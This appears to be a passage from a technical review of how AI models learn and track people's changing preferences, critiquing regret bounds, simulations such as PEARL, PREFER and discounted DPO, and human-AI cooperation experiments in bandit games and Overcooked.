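*PEARL* (Gangadharaiah and Narayanaswamy, 2026) starts with real ratings from the PRISM dataset, in which 1,500 people rated responses from 21 language models. The assistant chooses one of four recorded responses to a person's prompt, and its reward is that person's rating on a scale from 0 to 1. The assistant first trains on half of each person's ratings. *PEARL* then reverses some people's ratings, so that a response worth 0.9 becomes worth 0.1.

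The paper proves that an assistant that never updates its model has linear regret after such a reversal. If a fraction $f$ of people change and each choice for them now loses $\bar\Delta$ on average, the regret over the next $n$ rounds is at least $f n \bar\Delta$. With half the people reversed and an average loss of 0.6, the bound is 3,000 over 10,000 rounds. The theorem is stated for any policy that relies on a frozen model, but the proof covers only one that always picks the response with the highest predicted value, and picking at random would lose less.

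An assistant that keeps learning can recover, but it may have to try responses that it expects to be bad. PEARL uses selective forgetting to decide which ones to try. A neural network converts each combination of person and response into a list of 128 features, $g$, and predicts a reward $\mu$. The assistant also keeps a matrix $M$ that records how uncertain it is about each direction in the space of features. It picks the response with the highest value of

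$$\mu + \gamma\, \varepsilon_u \sqrt{g^\top M g},$$

where $\varepsilon_u$ is a running average of its recent errors for that person and $\gamma$ is a constant. Each observation reduces the uncertainty in the direction of $g$. If the latest error $e$ is larger than $\varepsilon_u$, the assistant then adds some uncertainty back, replacing $M$ with $M + \eta e^2 g g^\top$.

Suppose one feature represents length and another formality, and $M$ has an entry of 0.01 for each. The assistant picks a long response, predicts a reward of 0.9 and gets 0.1. With $\eta = 0.01$, the entry for length rises to about 0.016, while the entry for formality stays at 0.01. A restart would have raised both entries, forcing the assistant to relearn what it already knew about formality.

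The table shows the average reward after ten passes through the data. "Greedy" is an assistant that updates its model but never explores.

| People who reversed | Never updates | Greedy | PEARL without added uncertainty | PEARL | Random choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.664 | 0.684 | – | 0.681 | 0.554 |
| 25% | 0.604 | 0.631 | 0.649 | 0.651 | 0.548 |
| 50% | 0.541 | 0.601 | 0.616 | 0.641 | 0.542 |
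| 75% | 0.480 | 0.621 | 0.640 | 0.667 | 0.537 |

The best of the four responses has an average value of 0.875. When half the people reverse their preferences, PEARL's dynamic regret, or shortfall from that best response, is 0.234 per choice, compared with 0.274 for the greedy assistant.

These averages combine a large gain for people whose preferences had reversed with a loss for those whose preferences hadn't. In the first group, PEARL's regret was 0.227 per choice, compared with 0.355 for the greedy assistant. In the second, it was 0.240, compared with 0.190. Gangadharaiah and Narayanaswamy describe the two methods as performing similarly for the second group, which is hard to reconcile with these figures. The loss may occur because everyone shares the same matrix, so one person's surprises can make the assistant explore more with someone else.

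The results also depend on the number of passes, which was ten. Each person has only about three conversations in the data, and the simulation repeats them with the same four responses. After one pass with half the people reversed, PEARL scored 0.544, while the greedy assistant and random choice both scored 0.541. With 25% reversed, the greedy assistant was ahead of PEARL by 0.013, and with 75% reversed, PEARL was ahead of the greedy assistant by 0.047. People don't have the same conversation with an assistant ten times, so the results after one pass are probably closer to ordinary use.

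Methods that forget everything equally did worse after ten passes. With half the people reversed, the best sliding window scored 0.560, and an assistant that reset its whole uncertainty matrix when errors were high scored 0.621. The paper's explanation is that a preference usually changes in some respects but not others. For example, someone who starts to want longer answers still wants accurate ones. But the simulation doesn't test this, because it reverses a person's entire reward, so someone who liked accurate answers now prefers inaccurate ones. Only other people's preferences stay the same. The rule about surprises also seems to matter little, since adding uncertainty after every choice scored 0.637, almost as high as PEARL's score.

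In a smaller simulation, ten artificial people chose repeatedly from the same ten options, and every person's preferences reversed. The greedy assistant scored 0.711, below the 0.776 for random choice, because it kept picking the options it had previously ranked highest and learned nothing about the others. PEARL scored 0.848, with an exploration constant $\gamma$ of 100 instead of 4.

The paper also gives an upper bound on PEARL's regret, but it is too loose to explain these results. For 750 people whose preferences change and who make about 33 choices each, the bound's main term is about 161,000, while their total regret can be at most about 25,000.

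### Changing interests in product reviews

In *PREFER*, Roy, Capponi and Goyal (2026) study an assistant that summarises product reviews. It selects sentences from the reviews, and a language model rewrites them as a summary. The researchers group sentences from Amazon reviews of beauty products into ten aspects, such as how well a washcloth exfoliates. The hidden preference is a list of ten weights, one for each aspect, that add up to 1.

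After each summary, the person gives a score between 0 and 1, and the assistant subtracts the running average of past scores. Let $\tilde f_t$ be the result, and let $z_{t,k}$ be the share of aspect $k$ in the selected sentences. The assistant updates its estimates of the ten weights using the multiplicative-weights rule, with the factor $e^{\eta \tilde f_t z_{t,k}}$ for aspect $k$. Suppose there are only two aspects, scent and packaging, with equal estimated weights. If the sentences are 80% about scent and the score is 0.3 above average, then with $\eta = 1$ the estimate for scent rises from 0.5 to about 0.545. The assistant also keeps every estimate above a small minimum.

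The regret bound concerns a surrogate loss, which stands in for the usefulness of the summaries because the assistant can't observe that directly. If $w_t$ is the true list of weights and $\hat w_t$ the estimate, the surrogate regret is

$$\sum_{t=1}^T \tilde f_t\,(w_t - \hat w_t)\cdot z_t.$$

With a suitable minimum weight, the bound is of order $\sqrt T(1+P_T)$, ignoring logarithmic factors, where $P_T$ is the path length of the true weights. Gradient descent with a fixed step has a bound of the same form.

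Low surrogate regret doesn't mean that the estimates are right. Suppose a person cares only about scent, and the assistant keeps selecting sentences about packaging and scoring 0.2. The running average settles at 0.2, so $\tilde f_t$ becomes 0 and the surrogate regret stops growing, although every summary is useless. Roy and colleagues note that their analysis doesn't show that the assistant recovers the true preferences, or that it would have done worse by selecting other sentences. The bound is also loose: if the person's interest moves completely from one aspect to another within 100 rounds, the bound is at least 90% of the largest possible surrogate regret, even with the most favorable settings.

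They therefore measure tracking separately, using a simulated person whose noisy score rises with $w_t \cdot z_t$. The person's weight shifts steadily from one aspect to another over a fixed period and then stays constant. One version of the assistant selects sentences partly at random, and its estimates follow the shift after a delay. A second version always selects the sentences with the highest estimated scores. It recovers less well because it rarely shows the person anything about their new interest and so gets little evidence that the interest exists. The paper presents these results as curves and doesn't give a number for the tracking error.

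This comparison may be unfair to the second version. In tests with fixed preferences, updating the weights improved the match between its selected sentences and the person's interests by 0.19 with either 5 or 15 aspects, on a scale where a perfect match is 1, but by only 0.001 with 10 aspects, the number used in the main experiments. The second version may therefore have failed to track the drift because it could hardly learn with 10 aspects.

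The simulated person also describes reviews using the same ten aspects as the assistant. When a separately built set of aspects determined the scores, updating raised the average score by only 0.0047. When GPT-5-mini played five different customers, updating raised the score by 0.022. These gains suggest that the learning doesn't depend entirely on the shared aspects, though they aren't directly comparable because the scoring scales differ.

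### Old comparisons in a language model's training data

An earlier approach, from 2024, deals with drift before anyone uses the assistant. Direct preference optimisation trains a language model on pairs of responses, making the preferred response more likely relative to the other. The standard method gives every comparison the same weight, however old it is. Son, Bankes and colleagues (2025), in *Right Now, Wrong Then*, instead multiply the loss for a comparison made at step $t$ by $\gamma^{T-t-1}$, where $T$ is the present step. With $\gamma = 0.95$, a comparison from the previous step counts fully and one from 50 steps ago counts about 8%.

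Their regret is the expected reward that the finished model loses under the preference at step $T$, compared with the best policy for that preference, rather than a sum over rounds. For a simplified class of models with $d$ features, the bound is of order $d\sqrt{B_T}\,n^{-1/4}$, ignoring logarithms. Here $n$ is the number of comparisons, and $B_T$ limits the total drift and must be known in advance. If $B_T$ stays the same, halving the bound takes 16 times as many comparisons. If preferences keep drifting at a constant rate, $B_T$ grows with $n$ and the bound never shrinks. The model also stops learning once training ends, so, like the frozen assistant in the PEARL proof, it can't adapt if preferences change again.

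The experiments use Llama 2, a language model with 7 billion parameters, and measure how often it correctly predicts which of two responses is preferred at step $T$. In one experiment, the preferences shift gradually from survey answers given in the United States to those given in Germany, Japan or Brazil. The discounted method is right more than 60% of the time, and standard methods about 55%. In another, the preferences come from one automatic scoring model before a certain step and from a different one afterwards. When the switch comes late and changes most of the preferences, the discounted method is up to 20 percentage points more accurate than standard methods. When preferences don't change, the methods perform about equally well.

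The drift in these experiments is a change of country or scoring model, not a person changing their mind. In a third set of experiments, the scoring shifts from helpfulness to safety at step $t_{\text{cp}}$, and Son and colleagues set the discount factor to $1 - \ln(100)/(100 - t_{\text{cp}})$. Comparisons made just before the change then have a weight below 1%. An assistant in use wouldn't know when the change happens, and would have to estimate it or accept a worse discount factor.

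### Drift against a fixed comparator

A low regret figure can also come from a weak comparator. Wang (2026), in *When Individually Calibrated Models Become Collectively Miscalibrated*, simulates a learner that combines five predictors using multiplicative weights. The quality of the predictors drifts, rather than anyone's preference, and the comparator is the best fixed weighting in hindsight. The total regret over 1,000 rounds, calculated from the paper's normalised figures, was:

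| Drift | Half the standard learning rate | Standard rate | Twice the standard rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sudden change halfway through | 0.7 | 2.0 | 5.0 |
| Gradual change | 0.4 | 0.9 | 2.7 |
| Back and forth | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.7 |

The slowest rate did best in every case, and the back-and-forth drift looked easiest. Wang recommends a slow rate when the form of drift is unknown.

The ranking of the learning rates doesn't depend on the comparator. For a given sequence of rounds, every learner is measured against the same comparator, so a stronger one would add the same amount to each learner's regret. The slower learners therefore did lose less, but this may be because none of the three could follow the drift.

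Suppose a person wants tea for 500 mornings and then coffee for 500, and an assistant with full information uses multiplicative weights to choose between the two. The assistant spends the second half reversing the weight changes it made in the first, so its expected number of mistakes in one half nearly equals its expected number of correct choices in the other. At any learning rate, the expected total is between 500 and 500.5 wrong drinks. The best rate is zero, which means tossing a coin every morning. The assistant's external regret is below 1 at every learning rate, but an assistant that served whatever was right the day before would make at most two mistakes.

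The comparison between types of drift depends on the comparator. Wang notes that back-and-forth drift averages out, which makes the fixed weighting competitive and lowers the apparent regret.

### Partners who also act

Many researchers study cooperation in Overcooked, a test environment based on a video game. Two cooks share a small kitchen, where they fetch ingredients, fill pots and deliver soup. They can get in each other's way, and which tasks one cook should take on depends on what the other is doing.

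The standard reward is for delivering soup, but a person may also care about how the work is done, such as who carries the plates. Hidden-utility self-play, a method from 2023, prepares an assistant for this by training it with many simulated partners. Each partner has its own hidden reward for events in the kitchen, which can differ from the reward for soup. To work with all of them, the assistant has to learn to adapt to a new partner by watching what they do. However, each partner's hidden reward stays the same, so preferences vary between partners but don't change over time.

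*Learning Preferences without Interaction for Cooperative AI* considers people who can give only a little feedback in advance and can't take part in training. Its method alternates between learning from this feedback and practising cooperation, because learning a preference can make the assistant worse at working with varied partners. The tests in Overcooked cover several styles of preference.

To test the guarantees for assistance games, a researcher would have to change the partner's hidden preference during play and report the pair's regret. PEARL, PREFER and the language-model experiments include changing preferences, but their simulated people don't do any of the work. In hidden-utility self-play, the partners do some of the work, but their preferences don't change.

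Regret would also be hard to compute in Overcooked. In the drinks game, a researcher can find the best fixed pair by checking all 72 possibilities, but Overcooked has far too many policies for this. One could instead train a separate pair for each preference and use their scores to estimate the best achievable score. These pairs would know the preference from the start, so the resulting regret would include the score lost in communicating it.

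### How the choice of drift affects the results

The simulations differ in almost every part of their design:

| Simulation | What drifts | How fast | Who plays the human | Comparator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gangadharaiah and Narayanaswamy | The whole reward of some people | At once, or over three of ten passes | Recorded ratings, some of them reversed | Best of four responses in each round |
| Roy and colleagues | Weights on aspects of a product | Steadily over a fixed period | A formula based on the assistant's own aspects | True weights in each round |
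| Son and colleagues | Which response is preferred | At one step, or gradually | Scoring models and national surveys | In theory, the best policy for the final preference; in tests, the final preferences themselves |
| Wang | Quality of five predictors | Once, gradually, or back and forth | Nobody | Best fixed weighting |

These choices can affect which method scores higher. In a second PEARL experiment, the preferences of 75% of people change gradually over the first three passes and then stay fixed. The greedy assistant was ahead while preferences were changing, by 0.664 to 0.648 in the first pass and 0.603 to 0.595 in the third. PEARL overtook it only after the drift had stopped, and finished ahead by 0.641 to 0.605. The version without added uncertainty scored 0.639, so selective forgetting contributed almost nothing here. Gangadharaiah and Narayanaswamy don't test drift that continues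 indefinitely, because they consider it unrealistic. If some people's preferences keep changing, the greedy assistant might stay ahead.

Even the "gradual" drift in this experiment is odd, because each reward mixes the original rating with its reverse. During the first pass, the difference between any two responses is a third of its original size, and during the second it is equally small but reversed. The simulated person therefore becomes almost indifferent to everything on the way to their new preference. Someone who gradually comes to prefer longer answers wouldn't normally stop caring whether they are accurate. The simulated shopper in PREFER changes more plausibly, since halfway through the shift they care about both the old aspect and the new one.

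Before the assistant starts, the designers also fix how preferences will change. A simulated person never loses interest in packaging because the assistant keeps mentioning it, or comes to like long answers because the assistant keeps giving them. Good results on these oblivious sequences therefore give no evidence about performance when preferences respond to the assistant.

The share of people whose preferences change is another assumption. PEARL's lead over the greedy assistant is 0.020 when a quarter of people reverse their preferences and 0.046 when three quarters do, and it disappears when nobody does. The PRISM ratings come from real people, but the researchers added the reversals themselves, so the data are no evidence of which share is most realistic.

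## Experiments with people

Experiments show how an assistant performs with real people instead of simulated ones. In the studies below, people chose slot machines, stacked burgers, kept a circle small or cooked soup with an AI partner. Only the slot-machine and burger experiments measured regret, and no experimenter changed participants' goals partway through a task.

### Choosing slot machines together

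In *Partner-Aware Algorithms in Decentralized Cooperative Bandit Teams*, Bıyık, Lalitha and colleagues (2021) had 24 people play slot machines with an AI partner. Four machines stand in a grid, and each pays a coin with its own fixed probability. The person picks the row while the AI picks the column, and neither knows the other's choice in advance. Their shared goal is to win as many coins as possible. The person sees every coin, but the AI misses 60% of them and treats those rounds as losses.

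The main simulations in the paper use these probabilities:

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Top | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| Bottom | 0.2 | 0.6 |

The standard algorithm, upper confidence bound (UCB), adds a bonus for uncertainty to each machine's average payoff. In the naive version, each player aims for the machine with the highest total and assumes that the other will cooperate. If the person aims for top left and the AI for bottom right, they get top right, which pays only 0.4. They learn more about top right, but their estimates of the machines they were aiming for don't change, so they can repeat the mistake forever. In the simulations, their regret grew linearly.

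The partner-aware version makes the AI follow the person, who sees more of the coins:

1. The AI picks one of the person's last $W$ choices at random and predicts that they will repeat it.
2. It compares only the machines in that row and picks the column with the higher upper confidence bound.
3. It observes the person's actual choice and the result, and updates its estimates.

If the person has been choosing the top row, the AI goes left and they get the best machine. The missing coins don't affect this comparison on average, because the AI misses the same fraction from every machine. Missing feedback could affect an assistant's comparison of coffee and tea if its user says thank you more often for coffee.

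Bıyık and colleagues prove that regret grows as $\log T$ if $W = 1$ and the leader also uses UCB and plays each choice twice in a row. The constant in their theorem is smaller than their proof supports. For the grid above and an AI that sees half the coins, the bound from the proof falls below the largest possible regret only after about 24,000 rounds.

The participants weren't following UCB. Each person played 25 games of 1,000 rounds with each algorithm, with $W = 5$. Regret was lower with the partner-aware AI for 23 of the 24 people, and the difference was statistically significant for 14 of them. Over the 25 games, participants earned an average of 18,826 coins with the partner-aware AI and 17,717 with the naive one, a difference of about 44 coins per game.

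The comparator here is the best single machine, as it is for assistance regret if there is only one possible preference. However, the game does not involve communicating a preference that changes every round.

People also made fewer real decisions than the number of rounds suggests. Participants finished each game within a minute, making more than 16 choices per second. They probably stayed in one row for long stretches, which would make their next choice easy to predict. A person who thought about every choice might be harder to predict.

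### Slower choices in a burger restaurant

In a second experiment by Bıyık and colleagues, 58 people stacked burgers with a robot, most of them through an online interface. The person chose whether the patty or the cheese went first, and the robot chose tomato or lettuce for the next layer. The robot detected only half of the satisfied customers. Each algorithm made 20 practice burgers with a simulated partner, then 20 with the participant.

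Average regret was 2.7 with the partner-aware robot and 3.6 with the naive one. The average number of satisfied customers was 13.5 and 12.7, respectively. Regret depended at least as much on the person as on the algorithm. The 19 participants who were AI researchers had an average regret of 1.8 with the partner-aware robot and 2.8 with the naive one, compared with 3.1 and 4.1 for the other participants.

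Simulations gave more pessimistic results than the experiments with people. Bıyık and colleagues also paired their algorithm with a simulated leader based on a rule that earlier research had found to resemble human exploration. Regret grew linearly for all three values of $W$ they tried, whereas they report that human participants often achieved sublinear regret.

### Learning from movements alone

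The AI in those experiments knows that the person wants coins or satisfied customers, and it sees some of the rewards. Isa, Ratliff and Burden (2025), in *A Learning Algorithm That Attains the Human Optimum*, study a machine that knows neither the objective nor the reward. A possible application is an exoskeleton that helps someone walk with less effort but can't measure that effort.

In their game, a person moves a mouse to set a number $h$ while the machine sets a number $m$. The cost to both is

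$$c(h, m) = \tfrac12 h^2 + \tfrac12 m^2,$$

which the person sees as the radius of a circle. Their instructions are to keep the circle as small as possible. The best outcome is $h = m = 0$, but the machine sees only the two actions and has to find this point from how the person moves.

The machine keeps an estimate of the best pair of actions, $(\hat h, \hat m)$, and updates it using two trials:

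- In one trial, it holds its action at $\hat m$ and waits for the person to settle. Their action becomes the new $\hat h$.
- In the other, it moves along with the person, playing $m = \hat m + (h - \hat h)$. The action it ends up taking becomes the new $\hat m$.

Suppose $\hat h$ is correct at 0, but $\hat m$ is 0.6. If the machine's action shifts with the person's, the person can bring it closer to 0 by moving their own action below 0. The cost is lowest at $h = -0.3$, which gives $m = 0.3$ and halves the machine's error. The error halves with every update and is below 0.001 after ten. The machine doesn't have to work out the cost function, because the person does the optimising.

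Exploration usually lowers a bandit algorithm's reward, but in this game it does so only slightly. If $\hat m$ is off by $e$, the loss is $e^2/2$ when the machine keeps still but only $e^2/4$ when it moves along with the person.

Isa and colleagues tested this game with 80 people, ten at each of eight starting points. Each person completed ten updates, with two ten-second trials per update. Another 60 people played versions in which one or both players controlled two numbers. The machine's estimates converged towards the optimum in all four versions and closely matched simulations of a person who always responds perfectly.

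The experiment did not include a competing algorithm, and the results show how cost fell rather than total regret. Regret would be easy to calculate, because the lowest possible cost is zero and total cost therefore equals the regret against the best fixed pair of actions. The objective was hidden from the machine but fixed throughout. Isa and colleagues prescribed this objective, which they describe as a key limitation.

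### Convergence to a fixed optimum

Isa, Burden and Ratliff (2026), in *Achieving Alignment Through Adaptive Play*, prove convergence for a more general version of this method. Let $z_k$ be the pair's joint action after $k$ updates, $f$ its cost, and $f^*$ the lowest possible cost. Isa (2026), in a poster for the same paper, gives the result as

$$\mathbb{E}[f(z_k) - f^*] \le \rho^k\,(f(z_0) - f^*) + \varepsilon_\infty,$$

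where $\rho$ is below 1. The term $\varepsilon_\infty$ is a noise floor, which is zero if the person's responses contain no randomness. If the machine reacts more strongly to the person's movements, it can learn faster, but it also amplifies noise.

The theorem has three conditions. First, the slope of the cost must not change too abruptly. Second, the cost must satisfy the Polyak-Łojasiewicz condition, meaning it keeps a steep enough slope everywhere except at the optimum. The third condition, subspace alignment, concerns the directions in which the machine lets the person steer. Without a condition like this, the machine could keep offering directions in which the cost doesn't fall.

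The second condition generally excludes problems with two separate solutions, such as a bell code and its reverse. Any smooth path between them crosses a region of higher loss. At the highest point of the path that rises least, the slope is zero although the loss isn't minimal.

If there is no noise and the optimum stays fixed, the excess losses after each update add up to at most $(f(z_0)-f^*)/(1-\rho)$, regardless of the number of updates. But the noise floor allows a further loss of $\varepsilon_\infty$ after every update, so regret can grow linearly even if the preference never changes.

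The theorem doesn't cover a moving optimum. In the circle game, suppose the machine's best action shifts by 0.1 before every update. The machine still halves its error at each update, but the error settles at 0.1, and the machine loses 0.005 at every update after that. More generally, if the person's best action stays fixed and only the machine's best action moves, the machine's errors after each update add up to at most its initial error plus the path length of the optimum. This bound follows from the halving, but it requires the person to respond perfectly before the optimum moves again.

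How people respond may also depend on how fast the machine learns. In *Effect of Adaptation Rate and Cost Display in a Human-AI Interaction Game* (2024), people played a continuous game in which their cost could differ from the AI's. Play moved towards a Nash equilibrium, in which neither player leads, when the AI adapted slowly, and towards the outcome in which the person leads and the AI follows when it adapted quickly. These outcomes coincide at the optimum if both players have the same cost, but a machine that adapts faster to keep up with changing preferences may still change the behaviour it is learning from.

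### Cooking with an unfamiliar partner

Overcooked is a more complex test because the players share the work. Wang, Chuang and colleagues (2026) trained an assistant, *CooT*, on recordings of simulated cooks with hidden preferences. Each cook had a partner trained to respond to them as well as possible. CooT reads the last five episodes of play and predicts what such a partner would do next, so it can adapt to a new person without further training.

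In their experiment, 36 people played 32 rounds in one kitchen, eight with each of four assistants. The table also gives each assistant's average score with simulated partners in the same kitchen.

| Assistant | Score with people | Score with simulated partners | People who liked it best |
|---|---|---|---|
| CooT | 63.5 | 38.3 | 18 |
| Trained with a diverse population | 53.0 | 40.3 | 8 |
| Imitates recorded best responses | 51.0 | 26.2 | 5 |
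| Hidden-utility self-play | 40.5 | 41.1 | 5 |

Each soup is worth 20 points, so CooT's lead over the second-best assistant was about half a soup per round. Simulations didn't predict the ranking, since hidden-utility self-play scored highest with simulated partners but lowest with people.

CooT may have scored higher on average because it adapted faster, played better from the start, or both. Participants rated its adaptivity at 3.1, only slightly above the 2.9 for the assistant trained with a diverse population. In the simulations, CooT improved over roughly the first 15 episodes, but each person played only about half that many with it.

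Wang and colleagues also tested a sudden change of partner, but only in simulation. For example, they might replace a cook who liked to stand still with one who disliked picking up dishes. CooT needed between one and six episodes to reach its usual score with the new partner. It keeps only the five most recent episodes in memory, and longer memories made it perform worse. This test is close to changing a partner's hidden preference during play, but it measures recovery time rather than regret.

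For simulated partners, the paper also divides each assistant's score by the score of a best response, an assistant trained to play optimally with that partner. CooT's ratio in this kitchen averaged 0.47, so on average it scored less than half as much as the best response. Calculating this ratio for people would require training a best response to each participant, which would take far more play than anyone could provide.

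*Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (Zhang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) tested adaptation within a single game. Each of 73 participants played one 200-step episode with each of six assistants, in one of two kitchens. The paper's new assistant had trained with many simulated partners in many kitchens, but never in these two. It scored significantly higher than the other five, and participants rated it more adaptable and less frustrating.

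The assistant seems to adapt partly to its partner's skill. A classifier applied to the assistant's internal state could estimate how well trained a simulated partner was, and its estimates for people loosely matched the Overcooked experience they reported. The experiment doesn't show whether the assistant could follow a change in what someone wanted, because everyone had the same goal and played with each assistant only once.

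### What people want besides the score

In *Controllable Complementarity*, McDonald and Gonzalez (2025) studied what people value in an assistant besides making soup. They had 116 people play Overcooked with an assistant whose settings could encourage or discourage putting onions in the pot and delivering dishes. Participants chose the settings in some rounds, could see but not change them in others, and could not see them in the rest. After three rounds of each kind, they picked one kind of partner for a final round.

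Participants were most likely to choose the partner they could control. At the same score, they rated it 1.55 points more effective and 1.39 points more enjoyable than the partner with hidden settings, on a 21-point scale. An extra dish per round raised these ratings by 1.25 and 1.23 points, slightly less than control did. Visible settings that participants couldn't change made the partner seem more predictable, but not significantly more effective or enjoyable.

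In most kitchens, participants often chose settings that did no better than the alternatives, and sometimes worse, even though they received a bonus for each dish. Many encouraged one task and discouraged the other, and McDonald and Gonzalez suggest they may have preferred predictability. If so, regret calculated from dishes alone would count some of these choices as mistakes even though they gave people what they wanted.

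Lack of experience could also explain the choices. Participants had only three rounds per kitchen to try nine combinations of settings before the final choice. Researchers could distinguish the two explanations by telling participants the average score for each combination before they choose.

### Measuring drift and corrections in everyday use

To apply the theorems outside an experiment, a designer needs to know the variation budget $V_T$ and, for corrections, the fraction $\alpha$ of the possible improvement they achieve. The experiments above measure neither quantity.

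Logs of people using an assistant could help estimate $V_T$, but random variation can look like drift. Suppose someone rates the same tea every week for a year. Their liking for it never changes, but each rating has a random error with a standard deviation of 0.1. If the errors are normally distributed, successive ratings differ by about 0.11 on average. These differences add up to an apparent variation of about 5.8 for the year, although the true variation is zero. An assistant that relied on this estimate would restart much too often.

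Averaging the ratings over each quarter reduces the apparent variation to about 0.09, but it also hides any real change that lasts only a few weeks, such as a taste for iced tea during a heatwave.

A log also reflects the assistant that produced it, so researchers can't use it to separate drift in people's preferences from the assistant's influence. Randomly assigning groups of people to different assistants would help separate the two, at least on average.

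Corrections are hard to interpret because they don't show how much better the best option would have been. Someone who replaces water with tea shows only that they prefer tea to water. An experimenter could calculate $\alpha$ by assigning a known payment to each option, but the payments would give participants more reason to correct the assistant than people have when a drink is slightly disappointing.

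### How the experiments compare with the theorems

| Experiment | People | Play with each assistant | Regret measured? | Was the objective hidden from the assistant? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slot machines (Bıyık and colleagues) | 24 | 25 games of 1,000 rounds | Yes | No, but it missed 60% of the coins |
| Burgers (Bıyık and colleagues) | 58 | 20 burgers | Yes | No, but it missed half of the satisfied customers |
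| Circle (Isa and colleagues) | 140 | Ten updates | No | Yes |
| Overcooked (Wang and colleagues) | 36 | Eight rounds | No | No |
| Overcooked (Zhang and colleagues) | 73 | One episode | No | No |
| Overcooked with controls (McDonald and Gonzalez) | 116 | Three rounds per kitchen, plus a final choice | No | The score was known, but other preferences were visible only through the controls |

Ananthakrishnan and colleagues prove theorems about a person who learns a new preference every round and chooses an action that can signal it. None of these experiments has people do this. The circle game comes closest to hiding the preference from the machine, but the person has only one objective to reveal, and the machine can approach it gradually.

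The drinks game would make a simple experiment. Each round, the screen would show the participant a drink that the assistant can't see. The participant would press one of two keys, and the assistant would respond with a drink. Because the experimenter would know every preference, they could calculate assistance regret exactly. They could also compare preferences fixed in advance with preferences that respond to earlier play.

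At two seconds per round, 1,000 rounds would take about 33 minutes. With the same mix of preferences as in the original drinks game, the best fixed pair would earn about 800, compared with 500 for a pair that ignored the signals. So half an hour would be enough to see whether a pair had learned to communicate, but 10,000 rounds would take more than five and a half hours.
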